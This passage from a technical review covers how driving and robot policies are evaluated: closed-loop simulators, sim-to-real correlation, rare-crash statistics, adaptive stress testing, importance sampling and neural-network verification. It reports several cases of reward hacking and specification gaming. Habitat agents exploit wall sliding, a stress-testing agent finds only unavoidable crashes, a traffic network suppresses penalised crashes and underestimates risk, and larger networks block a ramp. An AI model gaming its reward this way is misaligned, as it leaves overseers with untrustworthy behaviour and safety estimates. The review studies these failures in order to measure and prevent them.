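| NAVSIM | The car follows the plan for four seconds | Recorded, in the first version | Collisions and leaving the road within those seconds | Errors that build up over a longer drive |
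| nuPlan, Waymax | The policy keeps replanning | Recorded or rule-based | Planning errors that build up | Camera errors, if the policy receives exact positions |
| CARLA | The policy keeps replanning | Scripted, and react to the car | Errors that build up over a whole route | Trouble with real camera images |
| AlpaSim | The policy keeps replanning from newly rendered images | Recorded | Camera and planning errors that build up | Behaviour far from the recorded path, and other drivers' reactions |

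NAVSIM's second version partly approximates a closed-loop test, although the policy still never observes the result of its own plan. This version adds images rendered in advance at positions, headings and speeds that differ from the recording, and gives more weight to images from states the policy is likely to reach.

Open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance less well as the drive gets longer. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran planners trained on recordings in closed loop for increasing lengths of time. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores dropped sharply once the simulated drive was longer than the planners' planning horizon. Part of the gap came from unfamiliar images, and adapting the vision network recovered most of that loss. The larger part came from scoring each plan during training as if the car would follow it to the end, although in closed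 loop the car keeps replanning.

### Right-angle turns

Even an ordinary turn at a junction can expose the difference. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published models and one of their own on 269 turns from three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct recorded drives: HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey. All seven models had learned mainly from recorded driving, and two, AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5, had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

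Four of the published models had a score on NAVSIM's second version, where they planned 86 to 95% of turns correctly. In closed loop, the same four passed 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop rule was more lenient because it ignored red lights. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100% of turns.

NAVSIM scores don't reveal the weakness, partly because about half of the benchmark's turn samples begin with the car already turning, and every model continues the turn. When the car has not yet begun to turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds, so it scores almost as well as one that turns.

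In closed loop, small heading errors were enough to cause failures. Gao and colleagues rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. When they rotated it in the worse direction for each model, three models failed roughly a fifth to a third of the turns they had otherwise passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused one failure in 176 runs. About half of the failed drives succeeded when the researchers corrected the heading of each plan, but almost none did when the correction was the same size in a random direction.

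The closed-loop simulators also disagreed with one another:

| Share of turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| KE:SAI's imitation-trained policy | 54% | 41% | 51% |

Five of the seven models had a "home" simulator, on which their developers had trained them or reported results. They passed an average of 64% of turns there and 36% in the other two simulators. Some of this gap may come from overfitting, and some from differences in cameras, route instructions and the controller that carries out the plans. A good score in one closed-loop simulator is therefore weak evidence about performance in another, and presumably weaker evidence about performance on the road.

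A total score can hide poor performance on turns, even in closed-loop tests. WA-JEPA and KE:SAI's policy both scored 0.46 on HUGSIM, although one passed 68% of the turns and the other 51%. HUGSIM mostly tests reactions to cars that its designers added, and in a quarter of the scenarios one of these cars tries to hit the tested vehicle. A replay of the human drive, which cannot react, scores 0.88 without the added cars and 0.15 with them. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate for each manoeuvre alongside the total.

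### Robots that could not slide along walls

The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same test in it and in the real world. Kadian, Truong and colleagues did this for indoor navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019). They trained nine agents purely by reinforcement learning in the Habitat simulator. Each agent had to reach a given point using a colour or depth camera and an accurate reading of its own position.

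The researchers then arranged cardboard obstacles in three ways in a 6.5 by 10 metre room and scanned each arrangement to build a virtual copy. A small wheeled robot, the LoCoBot, made 405 runs in the room, which took about 40 hours. The agents completed the same runs in the virtual copies in less than a minute.

Nearly all the agents reached the goal almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. One cause was that Habitat let an agent that drove into a wall slide along it instead of stopping, as characters do in many video games. The agents had learned to use this to cut corners, but the real robot has bump sensors that stop it when it touches a wall. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through the wall, so some routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible route.

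To measure how well the simulator predicted the robot's results, Kadian and colleagues defined a sim-to-real correlation coefficient. If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all agents, then

SRCC = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²]

A value of 1 means that real scores rise in a straight line with simulated ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. The team tried 22 combinations of simulator settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination differed from the original only in having sliding turned off:

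| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improved figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose the settings using the same nine agents and room. But the change has a clear physical reason, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

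A high correlation also does not mean that the simulated scores are accurate. If three agents succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation and 50%, 40% and 30% of the time in reality, the correlation is exactly 1. The simulator would rank the agents correctly but overstate each one's success rate by 40 percentage points, so its scores would be a very poor guide to whether any of them is safe to use.

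The average results reported by Kadian and colleagues are less severe than their statement that policies that exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". On the measure that combines success with path length, the three agents trained with sliding scored 0.58 to 0.64 on the robot, and the six trained without it scored 0.33 to 0.74. Sliding did clearer harm to the accuracy of the simulator's scores, which were about 0.2 too high for two of the three agents trained with it.

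*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later adopted this fix, turning sliding off so that its agents could not exploit it. It also counted any run with more than 40 collisions as a failure.

Other robots still show a large gap between simulation and reality. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a four-legged robot that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. Over 200 paired runs, the simulated error in following a commanded speed had a correlation of just 0.07 with the real error. A learned correction that took the command into account raised this to 0.62. Both correlations are across runs of a single policy, whereas Kadian and colleagues compared different agents, so their correlations measure something different.

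### Reconstructed streets and real drives

Neural simulators such as AlpaSim render reconstructed streets, and their images look much more like real ones than CARLA's do. That does not establish that a policy will drive the same way in the simulator as it would on the road.

The closest thing to a direct check also comes from Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA. They compared real drives with simulated versions of the same scenes, covering 138 events at intersections and 75 on curvy roads. They used one driving policy, whose training they do not describe. Simulated and real results had a correlation above 0.9 for both the nearest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the lane centre.

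With a match this close, a company can use cheap simulated drives to sharpen an average from a few real ones. It takes the real average and adjusts it according to whether the real drives happened to cover easier or harder scenes than the larger simulated set. With n real drives, k additional simulated ones and a correlation of ρ, the adjustment leaves this fraction of the original variance:

1 − ρ² × k / (n + k)

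The intersection tests used 138 real drives and 781 simulated ones, with a correlation of 0.995 for the nearest distance. For these values the formula gives 0.16, an 84% reduction in variance, and the measured reduction was 83%. The team calculated that the same precision would have taken 807 real drives without simulation. With a correlation of 0.5, the same simulated drives would reduce the variance by only 21%.

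The result is encouraging, but the test used only one policy, so it does not show whether the simulator would rank several policies correctly, which Kadian and colleagues did test for their robot. Both measures are averages, so a simulator could reproduce typical distances but get rare near-collisions wrong. The test also used an internal simulator that the paper does not name, so the figures do not show how closely AlpaSim matches real drives. No published study appears to have run several driving policies both in AlpaSim and on public roads. In July 2026, KE:SAI presented a research vehicle that it plans to use for real-world tests.

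AlpaSim's images get worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded car's path, so a drive fails if the car strays more than 4 metres to either side of that path. A policy can therefore fail for taking a different but safe route. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a drive that failed this way without hitting anything or leaving the road.

AlpaSim's replayed traffic can also hit a slow car from behind, a problem described in the previous section. To measure the effect, Yin and colleagues tested a policy trained by self-play on 441 AlpaSim scenes. It scored 61.1 out of 100, and other cars hit it from behind in 147 scenes. AlpaSim does not count these collisions as failures, but they lower the score because they stop the car from making progress.

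They then continued the reinforcement learning with replayed traffic added. The score rose to 89.3, and the number of scenes with rear-end collisions fell to 13. About two-thirds of the gain came from scenes where the policy's car had previously been hit. Some of the improvement was probably real, since the number of scenes in which the policy itself failed fell from 54 to 40. But much of it came from learning to keep pace with cars that, unlike real drivers, never brake.

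### Private scenes in the AlpaSim challenge

Scores on public test scenes become less reliable as developers reuse the scenes. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good versions of a policy, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 1.9 points too high on average. If the team publishes only that score, readers will mistake the error for progress. On leaderboards where the top entries are a point or two apart, an error of this size is enough to change the ranking.

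Yin and colleagues tested on the 441 scenes in the public validation set for AlpaSim's larger track. Other published results on that track also use these scenes, because the track's test scenes are private. Yin and colleagues set aside 300 training scenes for choosing between versions of their self-play policy, so they did not select a version for its score on the 441 scenes. The field as a whole could still gradually favour methods that suit those scenes.

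Benchmarks can also overlap with each other and with training data. Odyssey and one AlpaSim track both use nuPlan recordings, and 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes came from drives that Gao and colleagues had used to train their own model. They found that the model had no measurable advantage on those scenes, but their test could only have detected a large one.

NVIDIA, KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong designed the 2026 AlpaSim challenge to limit such overfitting. Teams submit their policy as a software package, and the organisers run it on thousands of private test scenes from ten countries. The policy must fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second, which rules out some methods that are too slow for a car.

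According to NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), each team may make three official submissions a month across two tracks, one using NVIDIA's own driving data and the other using nuPlan. This limit makes it hard to tune a policy by trial and error against the leaderboard. The organisers also planned extra runs for at least the top three teams in each track, to reduce the effect of chance on the final ranking.

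The scoring had errors even though the scenes were private. An early version of the scoring counted violations in some scenes even when the car followed the human's path exactly, and the nuPlan track initially did not check whether cars left the road. In October, the organisers corrected a fault that had wrongly failed cars for leaving the 4-metre corridor, then scored the existing entries again. By then, teams had spent weeks using faulty scores to choose between versions of their policies.

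Testing on private scenes can reveal that a policy has overfitted to the public ones, but private scenes run in the same simulator and share its faults. In Habitat, the agents that slid along walls could have done the same in private rooms, so testing them there would not have exposed the problem. Kadian and colleagues discovered it only after the robot's results failed to match the simulator's.

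## Searching for failures and estimating how rare they are

An average over a few hundred simulated drives cannot reveal a crash that happens once in a million. The simplest way to measure such rare events is to drive real cars and count. If deaths occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of covering N miles without one is about e^(−λN). It falls to 5% when λN reaches 3. A fleet that covers N miles without a death therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that

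λ < 3 / N

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, the distance needed to show that it is at least as safe as they are. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that a car is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, takes 11 billion miles. Less serious events are easier to measure because they are more common, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to show that a car matches the human crash rate.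 These distances also change with the human rate. TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2024) gives 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles for 2023, which lowers the 275 million miles to about 238 million.

### What an update does to the count

Waymo has now driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so a fleet can cover distances of this size, but it takes years, and the software changes during that time. The formula holds only if λ stays the same, so miles driven by an old version can be counted for a new one only if the new one fails no more often. Suppose a company releases a new version every month and drives 2 million miles with each. If there are no deaths, one version's record shows only that its death rate is below 150 per 100 million miles, almost 140 times the human rate.

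The old miles still have some value, especially if the update is small. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation, and more training does not reliably make it safer. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) measured the failure rates of 50 versions of a simulated humanoid robot, saved at regular intervals as it learned to stand by reinforcement learning. The rate went up and down during training, and the last version was not the most reliable.

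Developers therefore need tests they can repeat after each update. Simulation allows this and also lets a program choose the most dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur.

### Turning a requirement into a search

Falsification searches for conditions under which a system violates a stated requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes methods that need no knowledge of the system's internal workings. These methods suit large neural networks, which are hard to analyse directly.

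The first step is to write the requirement so that a program can check it. Signal temporal logic is a common notation for this. In it, the rule that a car must always stay more than half a metre from a pedestrian becomes

□ (d > 0.5)

where d is the distance in metres and □ means "at every moment". The symbol ◇ means "at some moment", so ◇[0,100] (d_goal < 10) requires the car to come within 10 metres of its destination in the first 100 seconds. A developer needs both kinds of requirement, because the easiest way to avoid pedestrians is never to set off.

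Next, the program varies disturbances, which are things outside the car's control, such as when a pedestrian starts to cross, how fast they walk and how large the sensor errors are. It scores each run by its robustness, the margin by which the run met the requirement. For the half-metre rule, this is the smallest value of d − 0.5 during the run.

Suppose the pedestrian starts to cross after 2 seconds and the car gets no closer than 4.5 metres, which gives a robustness of 4. When the pedestrian starts at 3 seconds, the closest distance is 1.7 metres and the robustness falls to 1.2, so the search tries a slightly later start. At 3.4 seconds, the car comes within 0.3 metres and the robustness is −0.2, which is a violation. A pass-or-fail result would have been the same for the first two runs, so it could not have guided the search towards a later start.

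Real searches are harder because many disturbances interact, and a small change that lowers the margin may lead to a dead end. Some algorithms therefore occasionally accept a change that raises the margin, while others generate new scenarios from the most dangerous ones found so far. The number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the drive. With 10 options at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences, so a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. The survey by Corso and colleagues lists ways to measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possibilities, such as the size of the largest untested gap. Ruling out failures altogether requires a mathematical proof, covered in the next section, which holds only under its assumptions.

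### A second agent rewarded for likely crashes

Falsification may return a crash that requires an extraordinary coincidence. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. A second agent, trained by reinforcement learning, controls the surroundings of the system under test and earns more reward for failures caused by more likely events. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrates the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

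Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The car followed a version of the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model, so only the searching agent used reinforcement learning. That agent controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. Its reward was

- 0 for a collision
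- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if time ran out without a collision
- −log(1 + M) for every other step

M measures how far a disturbance is from what the pedestrian model predicts. The agent receives no penalty for a step with M at 0 and a penalty of 2.3 for one with M at 9. The penalty for failing to cause a collision is at least 10,000, so the agent first learns to cause one and then to do so with as little unusual behaviour as possible.

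In one of three scenarios, the search found a fault in the car's driving. The car ignored pedestrians until they were in the road, so it had too little time to brake when someone walked off the kerb at a steady pace. The obvious fix is to make the car respond to pedestrians before they leave the kerb. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned towards the car, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian.

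They also report that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search, an older method, needed. Their figures support this in only two of the three scenarios, and they multiplied the tree search count by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Without that multiplication, tree search reached a collision in about 18,500 steps in the scenario with the genuine fault, while reinforcement learning took 800,000. In all three scenarios, the collisions that reinforcement learning found were more likely to occur than those tree search found.

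Differential adaptive stress testing, a variant of the method also described by Lee, searches for failures that occur in one system but not in another. After updating a policy, a developer can use it to compare the old and new versions and look directly for faults that the update introduced.

### Weaker versions as a guide

Sometimes the only signal available to guide a search for failures is whether the agent crashed. Uesato and colleagues faced this problem with an agent trained by reinforcement learning to drive quickly without hitting the walls in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Twelve numbers described the shape of each track. After training, the typical agent hit a wall on about one random track in 1,000, too rarely for a program to learn quickly which tracks were dangerous.

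Earlier versions of the agent had crashed much more often, and their crashes were already on record. Uesato and colleagues used these records in three steps:

1. They trained a small network to predict the probability of a crash from the track's shape and the stage of training.
2. They drew 1,000 random tracks and picked the one with the highest predicted probability for the finished agent.
3. They ran the finished agent on that track, and repeated the second and third steps until it crashed.

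They tested the humanoid robot in the same way, with its starting pose in place of the track. The search figures are for the middle one of five agents:

| Task | Random tests | Guided tests |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

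The typical reduction for finding a driving failure was a factor of 198. The search time fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, plus about 5 minutes to train the predictor. For the humanoid, a 95% chance of seeing even one failure would have required random testing for longer than the robot's entire training. A team that tested at random for less time than it trained could easily have concluded that the robot never fell.

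Uesato and colleagues also tried reusing the starting poses that had led to falls during training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one of the agents. An agent can learn to handle the cases it practised and still have the underlying weakness.

The guided search relies on the finished agent failing in ways similar to its predecessors. This assumption is reasonable for failures such as taking sharp bends too fast, but less so for reward hacking. In the traffic experiments by Pan and colleagues, only the larger networks blocked the ramp, so records from weaker agents would have contained no examples of this behavior.

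### From crashes found to a crash rate

A guided search produces far more crashes than ordinary driving does, so the share of tests that end in a crash is not the crash rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each crash a weight:

P = (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × Iᵢ

N is the number of tests, and Iᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Situation xᵢ has probability p(xᵢ) in ordinary traffic and q(xᵢ) in the tests.

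Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one of every 1,000 encounters, and the car hits 1% of them. If it never crashes otherwise, its true rate is one crash per 100,000 encounters. In 10,000 ordinary simulated encounters, there is a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all. Now let the pedestrian step out in half of the simulations. In 10,000 tests there are 5,000 such encounters and about 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002, so the estimate is

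50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.00001

This is the true rate, with a standard error of about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million encounters to produce the same 50 crashes.

The choice of q determines how well this works. When crashes are partly random, as they are here, Uesato and colleagues show that the best q multiplies each situation's ordinary probability by the square root of its crash probability. A situation 100 times as likely to end in a crash as another should get 10 times the boost. Nobody knows the crash probabilities in advance, so the researchers trained a predictor to estimate them.

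A poor choice of q can make a car look safer than it is. Suppose the car in the example also crashes in one of every 100,000 encounters where nobody steps out, which doubles its true crash rate. The 10,000 tests include only 5,000 such encounters, so there is a 95% chance that none of them ends in a crash, in which case the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining 5% of cases, a single crash with a weight of about 2 makes the estimate roughly ten times too high. These errors average out over many repetitions, so the method is statistically unbiased, but a developer who runs it once will usually underestimate the crash rate.

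### Traffic trained to test a car

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) extended importance sampling to whole drives among many vehicles. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios p/q at every step, so if a program altered the behaviour of every car ten times a second, the weights would vary so widely that the estimate would be useless.

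Their simulated traffic therefore almost always follows a model of human driving built from recordings made in Michigan. At critical moments, a formula picks the vehicle and manoeuvre most likely to cause a crash, such as a sudden cut-in, and a neural network sets the probability that the vehicle carries it out. If human drivers would cut in with a probability of 0.0001 and the network raises this to 0.1, a cut-in multiplies the drive's weight by 0.001. Steps where the network doesn't change the probabilities leave the weight unchanged.

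Reinforcement learning trains the network, but ordinary training fails because almost every step is uneventful. In a simpler task, where the only aim was to make the tested car crash, a standard method made no progress. Feng and colleagues then discarded the 99.3% of steps at which the other vehicles' actions could make little difference, and the same method learned to cause crashes.

The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%:

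| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m drives | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km drives | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash in about one in 300 drives, compared with one in 6 million for ordinary traffic. After weighting, the crash rates, crash types and impact speeds matched those from 234 million ordinary simulated drives. This confirms that the weighting works. But both sets of drives used the same traffic model, so the match is not evidence that the model resembles real roads.

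The test-track results need more caution. A real Lincoln car drove around the tracks among simulated vehicles. Feng and colleagues simplified the traffic model for these tests because even the accelerated version would have needed around 10,000 laps, so the larger speed-ups on the tracks are not comparable with those from simulation. The car also received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests did not check whether its sensors would have detected them. Reinforcement learning was used to train only the traffic. The car itself ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a conventional planner.

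### Newer ways to search

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving system, a truck. Adaptive stress testing and a sampler based on a diffusion model both found failures where random testing found none. A statistical analysis then identified the patterns of sensor error common to these failures, which lets engineers reproduce the same kind of failure in other scenarios.

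Industry also uses subset simulation, according to practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026). The method breaks a rare event into steps that are each fairly common. Suppose one drive in ten brings the car within 5 metres of another vehicle, one in ten of those within 2 metres, one in ten of those within half a metre, and one in ten of those into contact. The crash probability is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but each step only requires estimating a probability of one in ten. The practitioners said the main difficulty is the large number of variables needed to describe a traffic scene.

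Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, change the tested model's weights so that it fails more often, then correct for the change by importance sampling. This resembles the use of weaker agents by Uesato and colleagues, except that it creates the weaker agent on purpose. They tested the method on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters and events as rare as one in a billion. The tests did not involve driving, but the method addresses a risk that driving policies share if they choose their actions partly at random.

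In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a small language model writes test scenarios, and a stronger one gives it advice when progress stalls. On average, 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, at a rate of 136 collisions per simulated hour. These figures measure how efficient the search is, not how safe the tested car is, because the system is designed to make collisions as frequent as possible. The results also do not establish whether dividing the work between the models helped or the stronger model just made better suggestions.

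*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to convert records of real crashes into tests, which experts would otherwise have to do by hand. The model writes the tests in a specialised scenario language. According to the paper, earlier attempts produced syntax errors and self-contradictory scenes.

World models, neural networks that generate the images the car's cameras would record next, can replace the simulator. *ZYT-World* (2026) describes a loop in which the policy plans a movement, the world model generates the resulting images, and the policy plans again. The images must arrive fast enough for the policy to react. They must also reflect each planned movement and stay consistent when the car returns to a place it has already passed. *CrashDojo* (2026) bases its world models on accidents, and *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical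 Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a simplified copy of one particular planner to generate scenes aimed at that planner.

Generated scenarios are better suited to finding failures than to measuring how often they happen. Importance sampling requires each scenario's probability in ordinary traffic, which a language model does not supply when it writes "a cyclist swerves around a parked van." World models can also introduce errors, such as a pedestrian who appears from nowhere, so developers need to check a crash in a generated scene before changing the policy in response.

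### Unavoidable crashes and a searcher that hacks its reward

An agent that searches for failures can also hack its reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) set up a crosswalk with two rule-based cars and two pedestrians and had the agent search for 25 failures. In all 25, the first car had stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian moved towards the car. The reward counted any contact or near-contact as a failure, so the agent found the kind that was easiest to produce, which no change to the car could have prevented.

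One fix adds reward for failures that differ from those already found. Of the 25 failures found with it, four involved the first car braking too little for a pedestrian and six involved the second car following the first too closely. The pedestrian still caused the other 15. A second fix counts a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal definition of safe distances and proper responses to danger. In a test with one car and one pedestrian, every collision found this way involved improper driving, and in most the car had driven improperly for more than a quarter of the time.

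Rules for assigning blame can also exclude too many crashes. In one crash under the original reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. The car was not at fault under the rules because it had not steered towards the pedestrian, although a more cautious driver might have stopped.

It may be better to search for crashes that the car could have avoided. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a language model to draft a formal description of which vehicle attacks and when the tested car can respond, and a program checks the result. Independent checks found 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid, and the scenarios made learned planners fail in situations where they could have avoided failure. When the method did not set the order of attack and response, 41% of the cut-ins became collisions with a car that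 had not reacted.

Reward hacking can also distort an estimate of risk. Feng and colleagues trained a network to control traffic and penalised it for each crash with a large weight in the estimate, because such crashes make the estimate unstable. If the network's own choices generate its training drives, the network can avoid the penalty by no longer producing those crashes. In their experiment, a network trained this way underestimated the crash rate. They avoided the problem by generating the training drives with a fixed policy, which chooses the dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1% at critical moments, regardless of what the network has learned.

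Counting failures also tempts researchers to count near-duplicates separately. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios, only four of which were distinct. The other 48 differed only in objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

### Traffic models and missing requirements

The accuracy of a crash rate estimated by importance sampling depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. In the study by Koren and colleagues, simulated pedestrians hold their course on average and deviate from it regardless of the approaching car. Real people hurry, hesitate or look at their phones, so the "most likely" crash in simulation may be rare on a real street.

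Some of these errors are easy to correct. If pedestrians in the worked example actually step out once in 200 encounters, each of the 50 crashes has a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.002, and the estimate rises to five crashes per 100,000 encounters. A developer can recalculate the rate under several plausible traffic models without running new simulations, and report the range. But reweighting can't account for events that the simulator never produces. The study by Feng and colleagues, for example, varies the vehicles' movements and the shape of the road, but not the weather. The assumed probabilities matter less for individual failures, because a team can reproduce a failure on a test track and fix it however often it happens.

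Missing requirements are harder to deal with, since a search finds only violations of requirements someone has written down. A search for collisions could miss a car that has learned to follow the car ahead instead of its route. A requirement copied from the reward also has the same gaps as the reward. For example, a search for cars that touch a red stop line would have missed the Tartu policy's detour around the line.

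One partial answer is to work from a list of known dangers. Public data can represent 16 of the pre-crash situations on the American road-safety agency's list, and *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* produced valid scenarios for 11 of them. But such lists come from human crashes, and a learned policy may fail in ways that people do not. Writing the requirement separately from the reward also helps. The Tartu team discovered the detour because it tested the policy in CARLA, which has its own rule for red lights.

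## Mathematical proofs and safeguards that run in the vehicle

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every situation in a stated range, including those that a search for failures has not tried. For a neural network, the property to prove consists of a range for each input and a condition on the output. A program looks for an input within those ranges whose output breaks the condition. If it can show that there is none, the property holds throughout those ranges.

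Suppose a tiny network slows a car when it drifts from the lane centre. Its input x is the sideways offset, from −1 to 1 metre, and its output y is the reduction in speed in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

The designers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds h₁ and h₂ separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so this method shows only that y is at most 2, which doesn't prove the property. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If x is positive or zero, h₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover every offset, so the property holds.

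The function max(0, x), known as a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks, and each one can double the number of cases a proof must consider. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes this exponential growth as a major obstacle.

### Collision advice for unmanned aircraft

The best-known early proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its engineers calculated the advice from a mathematical model of aircraft encounters and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. To save memory, they developed 45 small neural networks to replace the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks therefore learned by copying a calculated policy rather than by trial and error.

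Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total, and it scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

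Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties of these networks with a new algorithm. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first lets the ReLUs take inconsistent values. It then repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. Often, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest. The table shows seven of the ten properties:

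| Situation and required advice | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Other aircraft directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Each proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
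| Other aircraft near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the one network tested | 11 hours |

The failure in the last row confirmed a fault that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the requirement was at fault. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away.

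Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on every network. Their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its results are not quite strict proofs. They did not establish whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice will avoid a collision.

### What the tools can prove in 2025 and 2026

Verification tools have become much faster. An annual competition still includes 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks. These originally took anywhere from seconds to days to solve, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a limit of 116 seconds for each. The best tools calculate bounds on graphics processors and split the problem where the bounds are too loose.

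The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, twice as many as the driving policy that KE:SAI trained by imitation, but the properties for that network cover only small changes to the pixels of particular images. Another benchmark tests whether a network still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 20 m/s covers in half a microsecond.

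Some benchmarks require a property to hold in every state of a controlled machine, which is closer to what a driving policy needs. In one set, two to six numbers describe the state, and the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. The size of the region of states that a proof must cover therefore limits these proofs at least as much as the size of the network. A policy that receives the position and velocity of 20 nearby vehicles has at least 80 inputs. Splitting each input's range in half would create 2⁸⁰ regions, about 10²⁴.

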